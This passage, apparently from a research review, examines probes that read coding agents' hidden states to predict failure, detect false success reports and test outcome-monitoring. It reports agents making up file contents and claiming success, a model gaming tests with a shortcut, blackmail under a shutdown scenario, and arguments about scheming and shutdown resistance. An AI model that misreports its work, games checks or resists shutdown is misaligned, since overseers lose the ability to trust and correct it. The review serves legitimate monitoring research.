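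In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected 22,714 runs by two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The models attempted 1,231 tasks from real software projects, up to ten times each. The tasks came from SWE-Bench Verified, which uses Python, and SWE-Bench Pro, which is harder and covers several programming languages. The median run had 52 steps but two edits.

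After every edit, the researchers saved the program and ran checks on it. The result served as the label for everything the agent wrote until its next edit. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at every fifth token, using five of the layers, and tested them on tasks that the probes had not seen. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer:

| Property of the current program | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
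|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Passes the benchmark's tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Breaks a test that passed at the start | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.50. The signal was usually strongest in the middle layers. Probes trained on one benchmark kept much of their accuracy on the other. For example, Qwen's probes for passing the tests scored about 0.78 on the benchmark they were not trained on.

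The result in the first row probably has little to do with errors. On SWE-Bench Pro, Laguna's probe scored 0.76 after a single layer, when the model has done hardly any processing. The probe may be detecting which programming language the project uses, since some languages are harder to compile than others. It was also close to useless on the other benchmark. For predicting whether the code would pass the tests, the first layer gave only 0.59 to 0.66, so that result needs a different explanation.

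A probe for whether the agent's program passes its tests may be detecting how far the run has got. Before the first edit, the label describes the original program, which still has the bug and so fails the tests. A probe that detected only whether the agent had edited anything would therefore score well. Suppose that half of all readings come before the first edit, and that half of the later ones come from programs that pass. Out of 100 readings, 50 are from unedited programs, 25 are from edited programs that fail and 25 are from programs that pass. The probe would rank each passing reading above the 50 unedited ones and level with the 25 edited ones that fail. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC would be (50 + 12.5)/75, or 0.83.

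These proportions are invented, and the match with Qwen's score is a coincidence, but the example shows how much such a simple cue could contribute to the score. A baseline that used only the step number and the number of edits so far would test for this. Shuffling the labels doesn't, because it destroys every connection between the hidden states and the labels, including the one that comes from the cue.

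The readings might also reflect visible test results rather than the agent's own assessment. A researcher could separate the two by scoring the readings taken between an edit and the next test run, before the agent has seen what the edit did.

Silva and colleagues claim only that the hidden states contain the information. They say they haven't shown that the agent uses it.

### Predicting edits that the agent hasn't made

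Their more surprising claim concerns the future. They trained further probes to predict whether the program would pass its tests k steps later, for values of k up to 50, and call the reach of these predictions the agent's latent programming horizon. For Laguna, the best layer gave these approximate AUROCs:

| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
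| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The figures for zero steps differ from those in the first table because this test used only readings with at least 50 steps remaining. Silva and colleagues conclude that agents anticipate programs they will write up to about 25 steps later.

A probe could get the same scores without detecting any anticipation by the agent. A typical run has only two edits, so the program usually stays the same over five steps, and a probe that detects its present state can also predict its near future. Over longer distances, the probe could rely on the difficulty of the task, because an agent working on an easy task is more likely to have a passing program at any later point, whatever it is planning. Difficulty remains predictive at long distances, which would also explain why the scores level off after about 25 steps instead of falling to 0.50.

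To show anticipation, a probe would have to distinguish between attempts at the same task that are at the same stage but about to diverge. The data include up to ten attempts at each task, so a comparison close to this is possible.

### Different attempts at the same task

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, used about 10,000 of these runs and three much larger or more varied collections. They split the pooled AUROC as Bulut had done for reasoning problems. In the main collections, more than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute it consisted of runs on different tasks or by different models.

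A difficulty oracle measures how well task difficulty alone predicts failure. Like Bulut's proxy, it scores each run only by how often the same model's other attempts at that task failed. On 80,036 coding runs by three Llama models, it reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945, but its within-task AUROC is 0.50 by construction. A predictor that read the first five turns of each run scored 0.69 pooled and 0.54 within task.

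Silva and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states from the runs they had collected, taken after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, to predict whether each run would succeed. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. Only one combination of layer and turn was clearly above chance, at 0.551. The probes could almost perfectly identify which software project the agent was working on, so they weren't simply broken.

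At all four points, a baseline that used only three measures of the run's length so far had a pooled AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than that of the best Laguna probe. Within tasks, the baseline's AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level.

Published monitors did no better early on. Before the agent had taken any action, EarlyEval, a released system, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72, but its within-task score was necessarily 0.50. After one step, its 14 versions scored between 0.49 and 0.52 within task. Most of the early monitors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

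They also found that some evaluations use information that isn't available during the run. Testing a monitor a quarter of the way through a run requires knowing the run's final length, which is related to failure. When they rebuilt one such monitor, it scored 0.63 at the 25% mark but 0.57 at a fixed turn with about as much of the run to work from. The final length alone scored 0.61. Probe studies of reasoning traces that report results by percentage of the trace could have the same problem.

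### What survives of the first study

The reanalysis doesn't refute the first study, because the two sets of probes predict different things. Silva and colleagues' probes mostly predicted whether the program was correct at the time or would be some steps later, using readings from throughout the run. The reanalysis's probes predicted the final outcome, using readings that ended at turn ten, when many of the agents had probably not yet edited anything. The reanalysis also left out Laguna runs longer than 16,000 tokens to save memory.

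The finding that hidden states contain information about the current program therefore holds, including on unseen tasks and across benchmarks. However, nobody has shown how much of this signal would remain after controlling for the stage of the run and visible test results. If it remains, it would be the more useful one for an agent, because an agent deciding what to edit next needs to know whether its program works now.

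The claim about anticipation has less support. If agents represented the success of edits 25 steps before making them, those representations should help separate good attempts from bad ones early in the run. For Laguna, the within-task test made values above about 0.55 unlikely, though it could easily have missed a weaker signal of around 0.53. But Laguna's pooled score at 25 steps on SWE-Bench Verified was itself only about 0.55, so there was little anticipation to explain, and task difficulty could account for all of it. The higher score on SWE-Bench Pro, 0.65, hasn't had a within-task test.

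### Late failures and weaker agents

Failure becomes easier to detect as a run goes on, at least for some agents. Among 63,657 Llama runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Both figures cover the same runs, so the rise can't come from easy tasks finishing early. The AUROC was 0.653 after 20 turns, though this includes only runs that were still going. For a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the AUROC stayed at chance through turn 20.

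The same contrast appeared in a collection of runs by 17 models. Failures were harder to predict in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.66. The within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat this as an association because the models differ in many other ways. One plausible reason is that weak agents fail by looping or making calls that return errors, while strong ones more often fail by finishing work that looks reasonable but misses something.

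All of these figures come from predictors based on the agent's behaviour, such as message lengths, error words and repeated actions, so they show when failure becomes visible from outside. The most informative experiment for an internal signal would be a within-task test of hidden states late in a strong agent's run, where behaviour reveals little about the outcome. The reanalysis didn't include this test. On complete Laguna and Qwen runs, predictors using behaviour alone reached 0.656, which a late probe would have to beat.

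### Stopping a failing run early

Much of the interest in these probes comes from wanting to avoid wasting resources on agent runs that are going to fail. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used hidden states to stop such runs. They tested three small models (1.7 to 7 billion parameters) on TextCraft, a game of crafting items from recipes, and WebShop, where an agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a request.

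A linear probe read the last token of the agent's action in each of the first six rounds. If the probe's score passed that round's threshold, the run ended. Each check could stop a run that would have succeeded. If two checks each let through 98% of the successful runs, together they let through 98% when they stop the same runs, but only 96% when they stop different ones. The researchers therefore searched for six thresholds that together would save as many tokens as possible while letting a chosen share of successful runs pass every check.

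With that share set at 90%, the method saved up to 60.2% of the tokens on TextCraft and up to 54.9% on WebShop. The single best check alone saved 40.1% on TextCraft and 8.3% on WebShop. At a stricter target of 95%, the hidden-state probe saved 41.6% for one WebShop model, compared with 9.9% for a monitor that used response length, log-probability and the number of earlier error messages.

In two of the TextCraft settings, the probe predicted failure in the first round with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81. The agent had taken one action and the game had not yet responded, so the agent had no feedback to indicate that anything was wrong. However, these scores pool attempts across tasks. With 100 tasks and eight attempts at each, at most 1% of the pairs compare attempts at the same task, so the scores could reflect almost entirely which items are hard to make. The probes were not trained on their test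 tasks, but they could still have learned signs of difficulty that carry over to new tasks, such as a long recipe.

The WebShop results are harder to explain that way. For Qwen3-1.7B, the AUROC rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third. The task doesn't get harder between rounds, so the probe must be picking up something new. That could be a mistake by the agent, but it could also be a page of search results with no suitable product, which would show that the task was hard from the start. The agents are also weak, and weak agents' failures tend to be easier to detect. Eight attempts per task on TextCraft and four on WebShop would be enough to calculate within-task scores, but Ruan and colleagues report only pooled ones.

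For saving tokens, it matters little whether a probe detects errors in the attempt or only the difficulty of the task, because abandoning hard tasks saves money either way. But among attempts that would have succeeded, a probe that detects only difficulty would stop the rare ones on hard tasks first.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget, so that tokens saved on one task could be spent on others. They compared stopping unpromising runs with choosing tasks based on another model's success rates. With 2 million tokens, Qwen solved about 162 of 500 tasks when they were chosen this way, compared with 53 when it took them in turn. The choosing method had an unfair advantage because it used advance knowledge of how many tokens each task took on average. On Laguna's runs, adding an early monitor to stop unpromising runs to such a method left the number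 of solved tasks the same or slightly lower.

They then simulated better monitors to see how good one would have to be. Stopping runs after five turns helped only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. When a monitor stops a run that would have succeeded, the agent has to make another attempt, and when the monitor correctly stops a failing run on a hard task, the next attempt will probably fail too.

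### Reporting success after a failure

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which an agent couldn't complete a task as instructed but reported that it had. For instance, an agent that couldn't open a file might make up plausible contents and summarize them as if they came from the file. The researchers avoid calling this deception, because a false report doesn't show that the agent intended to mislead anyone.

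Each run receives two yes-or-no judgements, one on whether the record shows that the agent completed the task and one on whether the agent's final report claims that it did. A run counts as unfaithful if the agent reports completing the task but the record does not show that it did. If the agent fails and reports the failure, the run counts as faithful. Of 3,210 runs by three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, 940 were unfaithful.

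The probe combined hidden states from the first step, the last step and the two or three steps before the last. These states were read at the end of each step's input, so even the last one preceded the final report. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93 for the three models. Two outside language models used as judges reached about 0.84 at best, even with the complete record of the run, though they had no labelled examples to learn from.

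The dataset makes the classification easier than it sounds, because every unfaithful run came from a task that the researchers had set up to fail, with missing files, decoy sources or broken downloads. The faithful runs were either honest failures on those tasks or successes on ordinary ones. If half of the faithful runs were successes, a probe that detected only whether a task was rigged would have an AUROC of 0.75.

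Some results suggest that the probe uses information about the task. Leaving out the hidden state from the first step, before the agent has done anything, lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05. For Qwen3-8B, the unfaithful runs already had high scores early on. Comparing agents that admitted the failure with agents that didn't, on rigged tasks only, would remove this problem.

Xu and colleagues also used the probe to intervene. When its score passed 0.5, they prompted the agent to check whether it had evidence for its claims. Under instructions that discouraged giving up, the share of unfaithful reports fell from 57.9% to 18.4% for Gemma3-12B and from 80.9% to 19.7% for Qwen3-8B. Telling the agents to be honest instead lowered the shares to 37.7% and 33.1%, and combining the two methods lowered them to 14.0% and 9.8%.

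This is a large practical benefit, but the prompt may have contributed more to it than the probe did. The comparison groups received different starting instructions and no request to check their evidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same request would have worked as well if made at random moments.

An agent can falsely report success either because it has lost track of a failure or because its hidden state represents the failure but the report omits it. The probe's target includes both cases. To separate them, a researcher could train a new probe to distinguish failures from successes using only honest runs, then apply it to the unfaithful ones. A high failure score just before a report of success would be good evidence that the agent represented the failure but didn't report it, provided that the probe wasn't just detecting rigged tasks.

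### A direction that rises as tests fail

All the probes described so far in this section learned from labelled successes and failures, so they could have picked up anything that correlates with failure. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found a signal related to failure without such labels. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they looked for directions in the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts.

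They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the hidden states over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions:

emotion direction = mean(stories with this emotion) − mean(all emotions)

The researchers then removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text. The resulting directions seem to follow the meaning of a text and not only its wording. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, activity along some directions changed as the stated dose went from safe to dangerous. The researchers stress that none of this implies the model feels anything.

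The "desperate" direction mattered in coding tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet. In one, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, and one test allowed a tenth of a millisecond for 100,000 of them. Python's built-in function took about five times as long. But the numbers in every test list went up in equal steps, so a short formula could sum them almost instantly. A function that relied on this would pass the tests but give wrong answers for some other lists.

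In a published transcript, activity along the direction was low while the model read the task and tried the built-in function. It rose when the first test failed, kept rising over the next attempts, and was high as the model considered the shortcut. It dropped when the shortcut passed, rose partway back while the model checked the result, and dropped again at the end.

One chosen transcript can't show how reliably the "desperate" direction follows failure, but the steering experiment is stronger evidence that the direction affects behaviour. Across seven impossible tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers steered it away from "desperate" and about 70% when they steered it equally far towards "desperate". The "calm" direction had the opposite effect. In the summing task, the unsteered model cheated 30% of the time, and half as much steering moved the rate to 0% or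 100%.

When steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat on the summing task, its writing showed no clear signs of desperation, so a monitor that read only the text could have missed it.

### A record of failure or a response to it

The "desperate" direction is a poor candidate for a record of failure, meaning information that a particular attempt has gone wrong. It is also active when a user describes losing their savings and getting an eviction notice, and it influences behaviour when no test has failed. In a scenario where the model learned that it was about to be shut down, steering towards the direction led to blackmail in 72% of runs, while steering away from it led to none. Someone who saw only this activity couldn't tell whether the agent had failed a test, was under threat or was reading about somebody else's troubles.

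The direction's drop at the end of the coding transcript supports the same interpretation. The user had asked for a function that adds up lists, and the model's function passed the tests but still got some sums wrong. A signal of external correctness should have stayed high, but the direction fell when the pressure from the tests went away.

Activity along the "desperate" direction doesn't behave like a prediction error either, because in the transcript it built up as tests failed. A prediction error, which the dopamine neurons were supposed to track, should shrink as failure becomes expected, so the third failed test should produce a smaller one than the first.

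The evidence better fits a response to failure, a state that failures help cause and that changes what the model does next. Steering shows that the direction can change the rate of cheating while the task and its tests stay the same. It is weaker evidence that the natural rise in activity after a failed test leads an unsteered model to cheat. The fall in cheating from 30% to 0% in the summing task suggests that the normal level of activity contributes, but steering can push activity below any level that occurs naturally. A more direct experiment would remove only the increase that follows a failed test.

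The model still needs some record of a failure to react to it. In this case the record could be the text of the test output, which the model can attend to at any later step. Similarly, Sofroniew and colleagues report that the emotion directions represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current token, and don't by themselves track the state of the assistant or anyone else over time. The model can still keep track by attending to earlier tokens. A monitor that reads a single token may therefore miss a reaction that was obvious a few sentences earlier.

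Some of their other examples come closer to error detection. While processing a document, the model counted 21 customers where the text gave a total of 20, and the "panicked" direction became active as it decided to count again. No tool had returned an error message. But the example doesn't show that the direction reacts to mismatches in general, because the researchers found such cases by searching for the transcripts where each direction was most active, and the model had also put the mismatch into words.

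### The case for internal monitors

Developers have a growing reason to monitor agents' internal activity instead of relying on what agents write. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey noted that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argued that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's internal activity.

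## Whether error signals can measure outcome-monitoring

An agent that keeps working after a failed test may be comparing the result with its goal, or it may only have a habit of retrying. The two are hard to tell apart from behavior alone, and the difference matters for an argument about what very capable AI systems will be like.

### Persistence and wanting

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) argues that succeeding at long tasks and wanting things are nearly the same fact. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody can list in advance, so a system can complete them reliably only if it keeps returning to the same target whatever gets in the way. Soares calls this pattern wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about what happens inside the system. For example, people might start to talk about a blender's goals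 if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Soares adds that a system's target may not be the one its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution favoured people who had many descendants, but people want good meals and admiring friends, and they invented birth control. A system that is good at overcoming obstacles might also treat an attempt to shut it down as an obstacle.

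Preliminary evidence suggests that adaptability correlates with success at long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports a correlation of 0.95 between scores on a simple test of adaptability and scores on the software benchmark SWE-bench. However, models that are better at one thing tend to be better at most things, so the correlation is weak evidence about what makes long tasks possible.

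Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that this sense of wanting is too weak to support conclusions about danger. Language-model agents already find ways around obstacles when someone asks them to. If that counts as wanting, people can change what the agent wants by changing the prompt, whereas arguments about AI risk depend on wants that people can't control or test for. Christiano does expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, but he attributes this to training that rewards them across many situations, not to long tasks in particular.

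Another commenter pointed out that a chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board. A third suggested that an agent trained on a person's hourly ratings might complete a six-month project while aiming only for the next good rating. Commenters whose views were closer to Soares's replied that prompted agents do want things, and that whether people can see and control those wants is a separate question. When one commenter predicted that AIs would write good novels while remaining as tool-like as GPT-4, others asked how anyone would measure "tool-like".

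Both sides agree that agents work round obstacles when told to, so more observations of ordinary behaviour won't settle the dispute. They disagree about which standard guides the work and whether it changes with the prompt, and an internal measure could help determine this. If an agent's error signal drops once the assigned task is done, that fits Christiano's account. If it stays high, the agent may be working to some other standard.

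Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give two further reasons to examine an agent's internals as well as its behaviour. An agent that fails may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it. And an agent with the wrong goals may behave well for as long as that is useful to it.

### Whether goals are real things inside a system

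An internal measure seems to assume that there is something inside to measure. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, distinguish two views. According to goal realism, goals are part of the basic explanation of what a system does. In the simplest version, the system has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. According to goal reductionism, talking about goals is only a way to describe patterns of behaviour. On this view, the system has learned many habits that different situations trigger, and people may find it convenient to call them a goal.

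Belrose and Pope favour reductionism. They argue that a fully separate goal slot would be wasteful, because a network trained for particular tasks does better by building the details of those tasks into everything it does. They add that even an explicit internal objective may not be what the system as a whole pursues. In their example, a hospital uses a language model to propose operation plans and a classifier to pick the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Given a huge number of proposals, this system would find plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room for ever and never operate, rather than start plotting against lawyers.

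The example shows that finding an objective inside a system isn't enough to predict what the system will do, but internal goals may still explain behaviour. One reply to the essay pointed out that people who buy a flight to New York usually do so because they want to go there and understand that the flight will get them there. Another critic noted that goals could reduce to an internal mechanism rather than to behaviour. Belrose later explained that the attack on goal realism was a fallback argument. The essay's main target was a claim about how likely AIs are to scheme, meaning to feign good behaviour to gain power later.

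Carlsmith, whose report on scheming the essay criticises, describes a spectrum. At one end is "clean" goal-directedness, where the goal could be swapped without changing the rest of the system. At the other is a tangle of local habits, impulses and desires. Carlsmith suspects that people are somewhere in the middle, since they can plan an unfamiliar task from a description but also find themselves reaching for a cookie as they walk past the jar.

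A model can monitor outcomes without a goal slot. The attention heads in the CountDown model compare a result with a target in the prompt, and this mechanism doesn't depend on a general-purpose engine. A reductionist can accept such a comparison as one of the learned habits that make it useful to speak of a goal. The dispute affects what can be concluded from a positive result more than whether the experiment is worth doing.

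### A brain response to errors

Researchers can measure error processing in people without relying on what those people report. *A Neural System for Error Detection and Compensation* (Gehring, Goss and colleagues, 1993) is an early study of one such measure, the error-related negativity. This is a brief negative voltage that appears over the front and middle of the scalp when people press the wrong button in a fast-choice task. It peaks within about a tenth of a second, too early to depend on feedback from the experimenter. The voltage was larger when the instructions stressed accuracy over speed, so it depends partly on how much errors matter to the task.

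The error-related negativity can also follow errors that people don't notice. In *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001) asked people to look away from a stimulus that suddenly appeared. Their eyes sometimes moved towards it first, often without their knowing. The negativity followed these errors whether or not people noticed them, while a later positive wave was stronger when they did. In a review, *Error awareness and the error-related negativity*, Wessel (2012) found that later studies disagreed about whether noticed errors produce a larger negativity, partly because they measured awareness in different ways.

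Researchers can disagree about what even a well-established signal represents. In *The Neural Basis of Error Detection*, Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004) argue that the error-related negativity could come from conflict between two responses. Just after someone presses the wrong button, the tendency to press the right one is still growing, so both responses are active at once. This conflict could produce the signal without any part of the brain comparing the result with the aim. Arithmetic probes raise a similar problem. They find both the right digit and the wrong one in the same hidden state, and a signal of conflict between the two would predict errors without any such comparison.

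### Food that a rat no longer wants

The outcome-devaluation test addresses the aim more directly. In *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. They then paired one of the foods with illness, the earned food for some rats and the free food for others. When the rats had access to the lever again, those that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that had learned to dislike the free food.

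The lever produced no food during this final test, so the rats could not learn from experience that pressing now led to something unpleasant. To press less from the start, they had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. In *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation*, Adams (1982) found that rats with much more training kept pressing even after the food had lost its value. The same action can therefore be goal-directed early in training and a habit later.

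The second finding has been hard to reproduce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments in which longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation. The test for goal-directed action can still be useful even if researchers can't reliably produce habits.

With language models, experimenters should change the value of an outcome while holding everything else constant, and measure the error signal before any new result arrives. They also have to check that the model has registered the instruction that changes the value.

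### Five criteria

The following criteria are put together here from this research and from the weaknesses of existing probe studies. They are not an established standard. An error signal would be good evidence of outcome-monitoring if it met all five:

1. **It tracks this attempt.** The signal should separate successful from failed attempts at the same task. Many early predictors of failure fall to chance under that comparison.
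2. **It changes with the aim.** If the output stays the same but the instruction makes it a success instead of a failure, the signal should change too.
3. **It updates on feedback.** The signal should move when a result arrives, including when the result is a plausible but wrong value with no error message attached.
4. **It holds for the model's own outputs.** Models often catch planted mistakes but accept their own.
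5. **It affects later processing.** Changing the signal should change what the model does next, as patching the state after an answer can change the model's verdict on it.

A signal could meet four of these criteria and still be something other than outcome-monitoring. For example, a reliable detector of broken code might meet every criterion except the second, because broken code is usually a failure.

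The second and fourth criteria are hard to test together. Holding the output fixed usually means pasting the same text under two instructions, but the model might never have written that text under at least one of them. The solution is to find an action that makes sense under both instructions.

### One run under two instructions

Suppose a coding agent receives one of two requests about a function that averages a list of numbers:

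- **Confirm:** "Show that the function handles missing values by writing a test that passes."
- **Reproduce:** "A customer says the function crashes on missing values. Write a test that fails because of this."

Under either request, a sensible agent writes a test containing a missing value and runs it. The researchers prepare two versions of the project, one with the bug and one without, so the result is either "1 failed" or "1 passed". They keep only cases where the agent writes the same test under both requests. A failed test means the agent has not met the first request but has met the second.

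The reading comes at the end of the test output, before the agent has written anything about it. The researchers use the probe's raw score, s = w·h + b, without the sigmoid. A higher score means that the attempt seems to have fallen short. They then calculate

D = [s(confirm, failed) − s(confirm, passed)] − [s(reproduce, failed) − s(reproduce, passed)]

The table shows invented scores for three probes:

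| Probe | Confirm, failed | Confirm, passed | Reproduce, failed | Reproduce, passed | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the aim | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 8 |
| Follows the word "failed" | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Follows both | 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

The third probe shows why D isn't enough by itself. Its error score depends partly on the aim but is still higher for the successful reproduction than for the unsuccessful one.

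Suppose the hidden state contains the request and the result but the model hasn't combined them, so that h = a + r, where a depends only on the request and r only on the result. A linear probe's score is then w·a + w·r + b. Within each bracket of the formula, w·a and b cancel out, so both brackets equal w·(r_failed − r_passed) and D is exactly 0, whatever the weights. A nonzero D means that the model has combined the request and the result somewhere before the reading. The test uses raw scores because the sigmoid could create a difference by itself.

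The combination could still be meaningless, because a network may mix many features together and a probe trained on these four cases might find a direction that fits them by chance. The researchers should train the probe on other tasks with varied aims, such as finding a file or confirming that it is gone, and winning a game or losing it on purpose. They should also check how well the same method detects an arbitrary combination, such as the test result and the first letter of the customer's name.

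A harder problem is that anyone who reads the request and the result can tell whether the attempt succeeded. A model that understands text about agents would probably represent success or failure for any agent's log, including one that a user has asked it to summarise. A further condition should therefore give the model another agent's log and a separate task, such as listing the files that agent opened. If the signal tracks the other agent's success or failure as strongly as the model's own, it reflects understanding of the text, and a monitor would need a way to distinguish the model's outcomes from those of other agents.

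The last step is an intervention. Raising the signal after a success should make the agent keep working, and lowering it after a failure should make it stop, under both requests. The researchers should also ask the altered model what the test result was. If it now reports "1 passed" as "1 failed", they have changed its record of the result and not the comparison. Leaving that case aside, the main possibilities are:

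| Signal follows the aim | Changing it alters the next step | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The signal reflects the test result or the wording |
| No | Yes | The signal influences the agent but isn't a comparison with the aim |
| Yes | No | The model makes the comparison, but may not use this signal |
| Yes | Yes, in the expected way for both requests | Good evidence of outcome-monitoring on the assigned task |

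A negative result in the first column would be weak evidence if the agent's choices followed the aim. An agent that stops after "1 failed" when reproducing a bug, but continues when confirming a fix, must have combined the request and the result somehow, so the probe may have missed that combination.

To match the devaluation test more closely, the researchers would have to change the request after the result appears. The hidden state at "1 failed" would already be fixed, so they would have to read the signal at a later token, between the new request and the agent's next action. If the signal changed there, the model would have reassessed the earlier result against the new request.

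### An agent crossing a grid

Arghal and colleagues ran an experiment with some of these elements. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, moves one square at a time through a grid with walls, 7 to 15 squares a side, until it reaches a goal square. The agent receives the complete grid as text, so the researchers can calculate the best moves and compare its choices with them.

The share of best moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The agent's choices therefore seem to depend on where the goal is rather than on a preference for certain layouts.

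In one set of grids, a key opened a door on the way to the goal, and the agent always collected it. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The 75% is less striking because about half of random moves on an open grid would also be towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games.

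They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from hidden states. Given a hidden state and the coordinates of a square, a small neural network identified what was in the square with 70% to 76% accuracy. A linear probe was only 39% accurate on 11-by-11 grids. The reconstructed maps were blurry but usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

When the agent made a bad move, the researchers checked whether it would have been right on the reconstructed map, which behaviour alone can't show. On average, 57.9% of the bad moves would have been. If the map shows what the model had registered about the grid, many of its mistakes came from a wrong picture of the grid rather than a failure to head for the goal.

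That figure should be compared with chance. On an open grid, two of the four moves usually shorten the path, so nearly half of all moves would match a map with random positions. In a maze, about a quarter would. The actual figures were above 80% on grids with few walls but only 37.4% in the densest mazes, so the explanation works much better on open grids. Overall, the true grid predicted about 87% of the agent's moves, compared with 82.5% for the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues attribute this gap to reducing a blurred map to a single position for the agent and the goal. Accuracy rose when they allowed several candidate positions, but allowing more positions also makes any move more likely to count as correct.

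Other probes predicted the agent's coming moves. Just before the agent acted, a probe identified the next move 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before the agent had reasoned about the grid. Predictions of all five first moves were more accurate before the reasoning, at 7.3%. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because a path to a distant goal often continues in the same direction.

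The causal evidence is weak. The researchers patched in hidden states from a grid where the agent or the goal had been moved. This changed the agent's choices only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or just before the action. Patching every layer at the grid tokens is close to editing the grid itself, so we learn little from it about how the model uses its internal map.

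The study finds traces of the aim, the current position and the plan, but it doesn't test whether the model registers that a move has taken it further from its aim. The same grids would suit that test. Researchers could instruct an agent to reach either the key or the goal square, and select runs that begin with the same moves. A step towards the key would then be progress in one case and a detour in the other.

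### Whether goal-directedness has an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such experiment can measure goal-directedness objectively. They start from a behavioural definition: a system is directed at a goal to the extent that pursuing it would predict the system's actions. A mouse heading for cheese in a maze fits this definition. But if the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering.

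They also ask how anyone could tell which goal the mouse has. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Researchers can always describe a goal in finer detail, and several descriptions may fit everything the mouse does.

It is also hard to identify a system's goal by looking inside it, because different systems, or different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. The goal may also depend on facts outside the system. For example, an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is going to Venus, whether or not the astronaut knows they are the same. To show the difficulty in practice, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

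The experiment is weak evidence against probes on hidden states. Rearranging a network's hidden units changes the order of its weights but not what it computes, so raw weights are difficult to compare across separately trained networks, even when the tasks differ. A probe on one model instead compares states in the same network as it processes different situations. The argument about different mechanisms is still a good reason not to expect a probe from one model to work on another.

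The argument about fine detail is stronger, and it also applies to the two-instruction test. A large D can't show whether the agent is trying to reproduce the crash or to please the user, because both aims predict the same four scores. Separating them would require a case where they conflict, and there would always be another pair of aims to separate. A devaluation test doesn't fully identify a rat's goal either, but it is still informative because it shows that pressing depends on the value of a particular food. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools if researchers make their assumptions clear.

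Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found neural activity in mice that tracks progress through a task. They take this to mean that an animal can reach a goal without representing the goal itself. This is encouraging for error signals because, if language models work in a similar way, a search for progress or shortfall might succeed where a search for a stored goal would fail.

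### Whose standard and whose goal

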